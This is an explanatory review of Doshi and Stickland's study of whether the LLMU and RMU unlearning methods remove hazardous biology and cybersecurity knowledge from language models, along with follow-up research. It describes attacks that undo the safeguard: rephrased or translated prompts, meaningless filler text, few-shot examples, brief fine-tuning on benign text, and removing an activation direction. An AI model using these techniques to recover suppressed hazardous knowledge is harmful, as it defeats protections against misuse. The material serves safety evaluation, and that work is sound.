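# Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn? Doshi and Stickland's test of two methods for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

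## The two unlearning methods and what they cost the models

Machine unlearning means changing the weights of a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps its other abilities. It was first used for privacy, because the law lets people ask a company to delete their data, and a model may have memorised it. More recently, researchers have applied it to hazardous knowledge in large language models, such as how to make a virus more transmissible or attack a computer network. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, first posted in November 2024, Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland of New York University tested whether two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, remove knowledge from a model or only stop the model from showing it. Simple changes to the prompt restored part of the lost accuracy, and a short training run on ordinary web text restored nearly all of it.

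### What unlearning is for

The standard safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced RMU, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. They also consider filtering dangerous text out of the training data. A customer with access to a fine-tuning service could put that material back by training the model further on a smaller set of texts, whereas a provider can run unlearning last, just before releasing the model. On the project's web page, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety promises that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

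Even a perfect unlearning method would have limits. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model may rebuild a deleted synthesis route from the harmless chemistry it still has. Much hazardous knowledge is also dual-use. Security engineers need to understand exploits as much as attackers do, so Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted professionals.

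Doshi and Stickland set three conditions for a good unlearning method. The model should lose access to the harmful information, its general capabilities should not suffer significantly, and nobody should be able to recover the information by fine-tuning the model, probing its internals or using any other strategy. The last condition is hard to meet because a model can stop answering questions on a topic while still retaining the information. A strict standard requires the unlearned model to be equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the forget set, the texts whose content is to be removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, found no method that meets this standard. Retraining a large model is far too expensive, so researchers normally have no such model for comparison. In practice, they attack the unlearned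 model to see how much of the information they can recover.

Doshi and Stickland used only black-box attacks. These require just the model's replies or a fine-tuning service, so an ordinary customer could carry them out.

### LLMU

Yao, Xu and Liu designed LLMU at ByteDance Research and presented it in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023). They had examples of bad outputs but none of good ones, so they aimed only to stop the model from producing the bad ones. They counted whitespace or nonsense in reply to a harmful question as success, and they expressly did not try to match a retrained model. Doshi and Stickland's third condition is therefore much stricter than any goal Yao, Xu and Liu set for LLMU.

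Ordinary training measures a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss. LLMU starts from the opposite move, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, and adds two further terms. One step looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$$

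Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the three $\epsilon$ values set how hard each term pulls.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}$ is the ordinary loss on the harmful replies with its sign flipped. Lowering it makes those replies less probable.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$ is the ordinary loss on random, unrelated replies paired with the harmful prompts. It teaches the model to meet a dangerous question with something irrelevant.
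- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nor}}$ applies to the retain set, the texts that stand for everything the model should keep. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the current one, which is zero when they agree and grows as they drift apart.

Yao and colleagues added the extra terms after simpler versions failed. They first tried gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches, the loss on harmful samples had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with only whitespace, but it could no longer answer normal questions either. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "### Answer:" over and over. Ordinary training on normal text did not repair this well, and the KL term did better.

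The random-reply term also helped, at least on questions and answers. It raised Llama 2 7B's score on normal questions from −4.25 to −3.44 on an automatic measure of answer quality, close to the original model's −3.34. The term made little difference to the same score when Yao and colleagues unlearned a Harry Potter novel, which is continuous prose.

Doshi and Stickland left out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$ because, they said, it suits question-and-answer data and theirs was running text. The Harry Potter result gives that choice some support. Still, the study's "LLMU" results are for a reduced version that keeps only gradient ascent and the KL term. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists that combination as a separate baseline from the random-reply method of Yao and colleagues.

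(Anyone who reads the third version of the paper should know about a slip here. In the limitations paragraph Doshi and Stickland write that they did not use $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}$. They must mean $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$, as their methods section has it; without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fgt}}$ there would be no unlearning at all, only a term that holds the model where it already is. They add that the missing loss might have improved the results.)

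### RMU

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a text. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces a fixed list of random numbers and all other text produces the same activations as before.

The procedure begins with a frozen copy of the original model and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) restates the recipe, each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ comes from a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the whole vector has length 1. It stays the same throughout training. A number $c$ stretches it to the desired size. Training then minimises

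$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \rVert_2^2$$

where $M(x)$ means the activations at layer $\ell$ for a text $x$, $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The second penalises any change on benign text, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. For the model Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. They found it enough to change the weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, and they confined the changes to the feed-forward blocks, where they took knowledge to be stored.

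*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that unlearning works when $c$ is larger than the normal length of the activation vector on the forget texts. This fits with how RMU was developed. Its predecessor, CUT, pushed activations along the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and for "You are an expert at" it. In further experiments, Li and colleagues found that the direction contributed nothing and that the effect came from making the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one. The resulting loss does not refer to particular facts, so a model can satisfy it by detecting hazardous text early on and making its activations large enough to obscure the information they carry.

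Li and colleagues offered evidence that the knowledge was inaccessible. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusal, against the larger model Yi-34B. GCG succeeded against the original in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Li and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning on the forget texts restored the cybersecurity score, but they considered that attack outside the situation RMU was meant for.

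### Models, data and the choice of checkpoints

Doshi and Stickland used two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which have about seven and eight billion parameters. They wanted instruction-trained models because their tests consist of questions. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the set-up is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new method on Zephyr-7B with RMU as the main baseline, and *Beyond Forgetting* counts gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

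Doshi and Stickland had each model unlearn two bodies of material. One was biology as a whole, which represented any case where a developer wants to remove an entire domain. They scraped the Wikipedia articles under biology-related categories, following subcategories down to a set depth, and used articles from randomly chosen other categories as the retain set. Some of the scraped articles, such as biographies of biologists, contain little biology. The researchers kept these to test whether the methods could handle noisy data. To measure how much biology each model lost, they used the biology-related subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects from law to physics.

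The other task came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions ask about precursors and neighbours of truly dangerous information, so that publishing them does no harm. As a check, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release, and Zephyr scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The forget texts are the research papers behind the biology questions and passages on hacking from GitHub, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. (Doshi and Stickland at one point name biology and chemistry as the parts they unlearned. Their training and their results cover biology and cybersecurity.)

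Two methods, two models and two tasks make eight unlearned models. For Zephyr with RMU on WMDP they took the model that Li and colleagues had released, and they trained the other seven themselves. LLMU ran for 5,000 steps, with a saved copy of the weights, a checkpoint, every 500. RMU ran for 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 50. They tried different settings, roughly ten runs per combination, until some checkpoint passed three tests at once:

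- accuracy below 20% on the target benchmark
- MMLU accuracy above 50%
- a score above 5 on MT-Bench, which poses open-ended questions with follow-ups and has a strong language model grade the replies from 1 to 10

The first threshold favours checkpoints that often give no option letter at all. Guessing among four options yields about 25%, so a model that had lost its knowledge of biology but still picked a letter every time would fail. Li and colleagues took the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer, so every question received an answer and an ignorant model scored near 25%. Doshi and Stickland scored the model's actual output and counted a stray character as a wrong answer. The RMU version of Zephyr scored 31.2% on WMDP biology in Li and colleagues' evaluation and 14.6% in Doshi and Stickland's. The prompts also differed slightly, because Doshi and Stickland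 removed the name of the subject, which had made models more likely to refuse.

### Damage to general ability

On WMDP, LLMU harmed the models much more than RMU did. It lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. Both final scores are just above the minimums in the selection rule, so they partly reflect the choice of minimums. With lower ones, Doshi and Stickland might well have accepted a worse model.

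Li and colleagues also got poor results in an earlier trial of LLMU on Zephyr, which included the random-reply term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$ but cut every text to 200 characters. WMDP biology accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Leaving out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rdn}}$ is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for LLMU's poor results.

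RMU's advantage over LLMU is less clear than the WMDP comparison suggests. On the Wikipedia biology task the two methods did about equally well, except that Llama, which originally scored 64.1% on the non-biology part of MMLU, kept 60.7% with LLMU and only 54.6% with RMU. Of the eight models, only Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, which RMU's inventors had tuned, avoided a noticeable drop in MMLU and MT-Bench. Even that model lost accuracy in some subjects. In Li and colleagues' figures for RMU on Zephyr, overall MMLU accuracy went from 58.1% to 57.1%, but virology went from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. The MMLU questions in those two subjects test introductory knowledge that the unlearning was not meant to remove.

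The two methods differ much more in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here a sample of web pages from the OpenWebText collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if there were eight equally likely options.

| Model | Original | LLMU, biology | LLMU, WMDP | RMU, biology | RMU, WMDP |
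|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7.90 | 2,130,000,000 | 30,300 | 10.3 | 8.49 |
| Llama | 13.6 | 2,870 | 25.7 | 38.6 | 16.5 |

Zephyr has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. After LLMU on WMDP, Zephyr predicts web text about as poorly as that. After LLMU on biology it does far worse, which means it gives almost no probability to some of the tokens that actually occur.

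The difference between the two losses explains much of this. RMU's forget term falls to zero once the activations reach $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so it stops changing the model. Gradient ascent has no such endpoint, because the loss on a token can grow without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) attributes the collapse into incoherent text that gradient ascent often causes to this divergence. The KL term works against this, but only on texts like those in the retain set.

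A model with a perplexity of two billion could still get more than half of MMLU right and hold a passable conversation, because very bad predictions on a minority of tokens can raise perplexity enormously. If Zephyr had a loss of 60 on a third of the tokens and predicted the rest as well as before, its perplexity would be around two billion. Such a high perplexity is a sign of serious damage somewhere in the model's predictions, but it is a poor guide to how an average reply reads.

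RMU was also cheaper to run, at about 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor against about an hour for LLMU.

Doshi and Stickland caution that training was highly stochastic with both methods, and that performance varied significantly between checkpoints even under identical settings. More frequent checkpoints might have changed the results, but they could not feasibly run every test on every one. Each combination is represented by a single checkpoint, so a gap of a few points on MMLU is weak evidence that one method is better. The differences in perplexity are harder to attribute to noise. LLMU's perplexity was higher than RMU's in all four pairings, by a factor of more than 70 in three of them and by about 50% in the other, Llama on WMDP.

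## Rephrased questions and solved examples: what prompting brought back

Doshi and Stickland first attacked the eight unlearned models by changing only the prompt. They asked the benchmark questions in 42 altered forms and looked for the one that recovered the most correct answers. Accuracy rose more than tenfold in one case. Much of the gain came from models that had stopped replying with an option letter and now did so again, so only part of it is evidence that knowledge survived.

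### The 42 prompts

Seventeen of the prompts are five-shot. Each gives the model five solved questions, with their correct letters, before the one it has to answer. Doshi and Stickland took the examples from a different MMLU subject for each prompt, including marketing, econometrics and jurisprudence. College chemistry and security studies are the closest to the unlearned material, so the examples can't supply the missing facts. They do show the model what an answer should look like.

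The other 25 prompts rewrite the question. The paper's sample question is harmless: "Which of the following structures should be visible on a dental panoramic radiograph?" Its options are lists of growing length, from the mandibular canal alone to the canal, the maxillary sinus, the hard palate and the zygomatic arch. The rewritings are:

- filler text in Latin, English or Hindi before the question (3 prompts)
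- the question as a conversation between two people, or as a poem (2); the radiograph poem opens "Amidst the dental realm, where shadows play", and the options stay as they were
- plainer words in place of technical terms, either in the question alone or in the answers too (2)
- variables such as X and Y in place of some terms, with their meanings given first (1)
- translation of question and options into French, German, Czech, Turkish, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Korean or Vietnamese (11)
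- one of the three fillers together with the conversation or the poem (6)

### Answering more often and answering better

Because a reply without an option letter counts as wrong, accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy when answered}$$

The share answered is the fraction of questions to which the model replies with one of the four letters. Accuracy when answered is the fraction of those replies that are correct. A prompt can raise the share answered without changing accuracy when answered. The share answered had plenty of room to rise, since the selection rule had left every unlearned model scoring below chance.

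Three of the eight combinations show how differently the same kind of gain can be interpreted. The original scores in the two WMDP rows come from other researchers' runs of the same base models. Pan and Wang (2026) measured Llama on cybersecurity in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, and Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured Zephyr on biology in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The last column is calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy when answered.

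| Model, method and task | Original accuracy | Unlearned accuracy | Best-prompt accuracy | Accuracy when answered, best prompt | Share answered, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 41.4% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 46.8% | 38% |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 69.6% | below 20% | 39.6% | 64.3% | 62% |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP biology | 64.4% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% | 91% |

The study's most striking number, an increase of 1,750%, comes from the first row. (The rounded figures give 1,680%.) The resulting accuracy of 17.8% is still worse than random guessing. The change of prompt made Llama answer far more often, but no more accurately when it did. Before the change, it named a letter on only about 2% of the 1,987 questions and got 51.4% of those right, which fits 19 correct replies out of 37. With the best prompt, it answered about 755 questions and got 46.8% of them right.

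Still, an accuracy of 46.8% on 755 questions is far above chance and slightly above the original model's score on the whole set, so LLMU can't have removed the knowledge behind those answers. It is harder to tell what knowledge Llama retained about the other 62% of questions, because a damaged model may produce a letter mainly on questions that are easy for it.

The biology result for Llama with LLMU is much stronger. The model answered only 62% of the questions but got 39.6% of the full set right. Guessing on the ones it answered would have given a score of about 15%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 64.3%, close to the original model's 69.6%. None of the prompts contained the answers, so most of the biology it needed for those questions must still have been in the weights.

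For Zephyr with RMU, the score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3% as the share of questions answered rose from 37% to 91%, but accuracy on answered questions fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. One way to correct for unanswered questions is to credit each with the 25% that a guess would earn on average. The unlearned model then scores 30.3%, and the best prompt brings it to 31.5%, a gain of only about one point. The same correction takes Llama from 25.5% to 33.3% on cybersecurity and gives it 49.2% on biology with its best prompt.

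A model needs little hazardous knowledge to score even 32%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous text out of training data, identifies 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions that three models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. The options in many questions therefore point to the answer, so a model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without the knowledge being tested.

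### What changed between the versions

The second version of the paper, dated 20 November 2024, did take accuracy when answered into account. Doshi and Stickland treated a value below 35% as successful unlearning, so they counted Llama with RMU on WMDP as a success. They wrote in the abstract that RMU better preserved general abilities "for similar or better unlearning".

In the third version, from February 2025, Doshi and Stickland replaced the 35% rule with a Z-test, which is used to check whether two percentages differ by more than chance would explain. In the abstract, they no longer claim that RMU unlearns better, and they conclude that both methods fail.

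The old rule's 35% threshold was arbitrary. Zephyr with RMU would fail it with the plain prompt (39.1%) and pass it with the best prompt (32.1%), although the best prompt was supposed to be the attack. But the rule at least used the right quantity, accuracy on the questions the model answered. A significance test on overall accuracy can't distinguish knowing more from answering more questions. Zephyr's overall accuracy rose from 14.6% to 29.3% over 1,273 questions. That rise is about nine standard errors, so any such test would find it significant, but nearly all of it came from answering a larger share of the questions.

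Reporting the best of 42 prompts also affects both versions. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 30%, sampling error on 1,273 questions would be about 1.3 points, and the highest of 42 independent measurements would overshoot by nearly 3 points. The real overshoot is probably smaller, because all the prompts use the same underlying questions. It can't explain Llama's 39.6% on biology, but it could easily explain the one point left for Zephyr with RMU after the correction for guessing.

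For a security test, it is reasonable to report the maximum score across prompts, because an attacker will use whichever prompt works best. But finding that prompt requires a set of questions with known answers. Choosing by overall accuracy also favours the prompts that most reliably get the model to answer with a letter, which may not be the ones that bring back the most knowledge.

### One model, 14.6% or 29.9%

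Łucki and colleagues tested the same public RMU version of Zephyr on the same biology questions. With no special prompt, it scored 29.9%, about twice the 14.6% that Doshi and Stickland found. Like Li and colleagues, they took the most likely letter as the model's answer, to detect knowledge that persists when a model declines to answer. For this model, changing the scoring rule raises the score as much as the best of 42 prompts did. Łucki and colleagues say the earlier study recovered "moderate amounts" of unlearned knowledge, but the RMU part of that recovery would mostly disappear under their own scoring rule.

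Taking the most likely letter as the answer seems the better way to find out what a model knows, but it also has problems. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) examines models unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimisation), a more stable method related to gradient ascent. NPO lowers the scores of all four letters to similarly low values, so which one scores highest means little. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that results can change again if researchers compare the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters.

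The multiple-choice scores in this literature are evidence about models' knowledge, and only indirectly about misuse, because they don't measure what a user would get from an open question. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the multiple-choice format keeps a model's refusal mechanism from engaging. Models correctly answered many WMDP questions when given four options but refused to answer them when the options were removed.

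### The same prompts on eight methods

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (June 2025), Jang, Hossain and colleagues repeated this kind of prompting on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku write new rephrasings of the WMDP biology questions, and scored the models on both their written answers and the answer letter to which they gave the highest probability.

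On the plain questions, the public RMU model scored 14.3% in their test, answering 36.9% of the questions and getting 38.7% of those right, which almost exactly matches the earlier study. But across their rephrasings, accuracy by written output ranged from 9.4% (the conversation) to 19.3% (Latin filler), well below the earlier study's 29.3%. Two runs of the Hindi translation gave 15.9% and 17.6%. When scored by the most probable answer letter, the model got 30.2% on the plain questions and between 27.4% and 33.4% on the altered ones. These figures cover only rephrasings, not five-shot prompts, which might have done better.

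Jang and colleagues then split the plain questions by whether the RMU model had answered with a letter. The letter the model gave the highest probability was right 38.9% of the time when it had, and 25.2% of the time, which is chance, when it hadn't. If the model had retained the knowledge and only failed to format its answers, accuracy on the questions it hadn't answered with a letter should have been well above 25%. They conclude that answer format explains many of the recoveries in earlier work better than retrieved knowledge does.

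But they also say that accuracy of around 40% on the answered questions supports Doshi and Stickland's idea that unlearning mainly suppresses output. Both readings can be partly right. RMU seems to have left some knowledge, or at least some ability to spot the right option, on about a third of the questions, and getting the model to answer the rest adds mostly guesses.

ELM (erasure of language memory), another of the eight methods, gave quite different results. Zephyr treated with ELM answered over 90% of the questions and got about 30% right. Putting a passage of meaningless Hindi before each question raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Better formatting can't explain this gain, because the model was already answering most of the questions. With Latin or English filler, accuracy reached only about 39%.

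(One entry in the results for ELM must be a slip. It puts accuracy on the plain questions at 18.3%, but the share answered and accuracy when answered in the same row multiply to 28.6%.)

The Hindi filler also worked on other ELM models. When the most likely answer letter was taken as the model's choice, the filler raised accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% for Mistral-7B and from 33.0% to 53.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of the Zephyr models. With the filler, probes could recover the right answer from the ELM model, but they recovered nothing useful from the RMU model with or without it. It is unclear why Hindi has this effect. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens may disrupt the suppression it learned.

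The remaining methods resisted the prompts, but some may have done so because they damaged the model's general ability, leaving less for any prompt to recover. Llama with TAR, a method meant to withstand tampering, scored 47.4% on a 100-question sample of MMLU, against 56.0% for Llama with RMU.

### Prompting tests from 2026

Pan and Wang retested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta and took the most likely letter as each answer, so unanswered questions can't distort their results. One of their methods, gradient ascent with a KL term, is close to the reduced LLMU of the original study. For models unlearned with this method, adding five solved sociology questions to the prompt raised the WMDP biology score from 26.5% to 32.1% on Llama and from 25.1% to 32.4% on Zephyr. The RMU models gained about one point or less. When the sociology examples were open questions without lettered options,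 Zephyr gained nothing and Llama about three points.

A gain of six or seven points looks small compared with Llama's 64.3% accuracy in the original study, but Pan and Wang's gradient-ascent models were in far worse condition. They scored 26.9% and 23.9% on MMLU, roughly chance, whereas Doshi and Stickland accepted no checkpoint below 50%.

Follow-up questions recovered much more, even from these damaged models. When Pan and Wang asked Llama to reconsider its answer, accuracy after gradient ascent with KL rose from 25.8% to 48.2%, though Zephyr reached only 29.2%. In a stricter test, they told the model that its first answer was wrong and barred it from choosing that letter again. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time, but the gradient-ascent models got 66.7% (Llama) and 62.2% (Zephyr) of these questions right, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge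 was still there.

RMU scored 36.8% and 34.9% in the same test. Pan and Wang suspect that its apparent robustness is rigidity, because the RMU models often repeated their first answer when told it was wrong. Rigidity fits how the models behaved when they could repeat themselves, but it doesn't fully explain why they still did little better than guessing when they were barred from choosing the same letter again.

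Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report much higher recovery in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), using open-ended questions and a more persistent attacker. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct facts about invented authors, then used four methods, including NPO and RMU, to make it forget two of those authors. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and revised those that failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective style, at 45% to 70%, so tests that rely on that format may understate what open-ended prompts can extract.

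These success rates need to be compared with the rate for a model that was never trained on data about the authors, which is probably well above zero. An attack counted as successful if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. When a human checked ten replies, they agreed with the judge on seven, and two of the three errors were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. The paper's showcase example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The answer is Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

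Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages without adversarial wording, and only 2.95% of the replies leaked the answer, as measured by word overlap. Two other papers from 2026 differ on how far unlearning in one language carries over to others. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, gradient ascent in English cut access to the target facts to nearly zero in every language tested, but it did similar damage to facts the model should have kept. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* reports that unlearning in English alone left a full-leakage rate of 0.553 across the six languages its models had acquired. Unlearning in all six reduced the rate to 0.137, while the rate of gibberish rose from 0.031 to 0.169.

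## Fine-tuning on unrelated text: how much came back, and was it still there?

Doshi and Stickland recovered far more accuracy by training the unlearned models a little further than by changing the prompt. They fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages they had also used to measure perplexity, and reran the benchmarks. Accuracy almost always returned to about its original level, and 100 steps were usually enough. The full 1,000 steps took only about 20 minutes on one A100.

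| Task | Model and method | Original | Unlearned | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Biology | Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| Biology | Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
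| WMDP biology | Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| WMDP biology | Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| WMDP biology | Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 41.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 41.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Llama, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 47.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Llama, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 46.8% |

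(The original scores here are Doshi and Stickland's own. On WMDP they are a few points higher than the scores from other researchers' runs in the earlier table on prompting.)

Eleven of the twelve scores end within two points of the original, and six of them are slightly above it, by margins small enough to be sampling error. Zephyr with RMU on biology recovered the least, but still regained 91% of the accuracy it had lost. An earlier version of the paper had counted Llama with RMU on WMDP as a success, and no prompt had lifted it above chance, but fine-tuning raised its biology score to 72.0%.

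### Recovered, or learned again?

Doshi and Stickland conclude that the two methods teach a model a filter that blocks answers on the topic but leave the information in place. To establish this, they would need a control that they don't report: a model that never had the knowledge, fine-tuned on the same text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that such a model should not acquire the forgotten content from harmless data. Without that control, we can't rule out that fine-tuning retaught the material, since OpenWebText is general web text with no filter for biology or hacking, or that it only got the models to reply with an option letter again.

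Restoring the answer format can't explain the RMU results. Before fine-tuning, Llama with RMU was right on 29.6% of the WMDP biology questions it answered. If fine-tuning had only made it answer the rest with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 30%, but it scored 72.0%. The LLMU models were much more accurate when they answered, up to 68.9% for Zephyr on WMDP biology, so better formatting could explain most of their gain. But accuracy that far above chance would itself be evidence that some knowledge survived.

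The closest thing to the missing control for learning the material anew is in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that subject. Practice with the multiple-choice format raised their WMDP biology score by only about two points. If a model without the knowledge is that slow to learn it from relevant text, 100 steps on assorted web pages are very unlikely to teach it.

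This comparison doesn't cover the table's results for cybersecurity or for the ordinary biology in the MMLU subjects. That biology appears on web pages far more often than the material in WMDP does.

### Recovery from ten examples

Another way to rule out new learning is to fine-tune on very little data. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on between 5 and 1,000 examples. Ten examples from the retain set, which has no overlap with the forget set, raised the RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. That is about 400 more correct answers, which ten texts on other subjects can't have supplied. The NPO model rose from 29.5% to 52.7%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, the hazardous knowledge returned fully for every method.

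They also tested a model trained to refuse questions on these topics using DPO (direct preference optimisation), a standard method of safety training. The same ten examples raised its score from 27.9% to 57.0%. The attack undid RMU more completely than it undid refusal training, although RMU's inventors had proposed unlearning as a safer alternative to refusal.

Łucki and colleagues also got the RMU model to 64.7% without any training. They compared its activations with those of the original model, found a direction at each layer that separated the two, and removed that direction while the model was running. The weights did not change, so this result is hard to explain unless they still held the knowledge.

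### Training on some removed facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around the problem of accidental teaching. They took a set of facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned it on some of the facts, $T$, and tested it on the others, $V$. Since nobody can work out the year of one event from the years of the others, training on $T$ should not help a model that has truly lost $V$. They measured

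$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same training, so that the two are compared after equal practice with the questions.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on random wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three. The facts came from historical dates, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In one experiment they applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered much of the unlearned material.

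A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model gets 70% right. A model that only guesses would then have a recovery rate of 36%, and a model with a rate of 88% would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original model's score.

They also ran a kind of control that Doshi and Stickland did not. For a set of random birthdays of invented people, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on $T$ and tested it on $V$. The best score they got was 31.2%, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, which is not far above chance.

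The birthdays also gave a different result from the other facts. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before they could unlearn them. Afterwards, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient ascent and for wrong answers. That is about what guessing would produce, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays. Because the test can produce low recovery rates, the high rates for pretrained knowledge are more convincing. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on recently taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

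### Answers in free text

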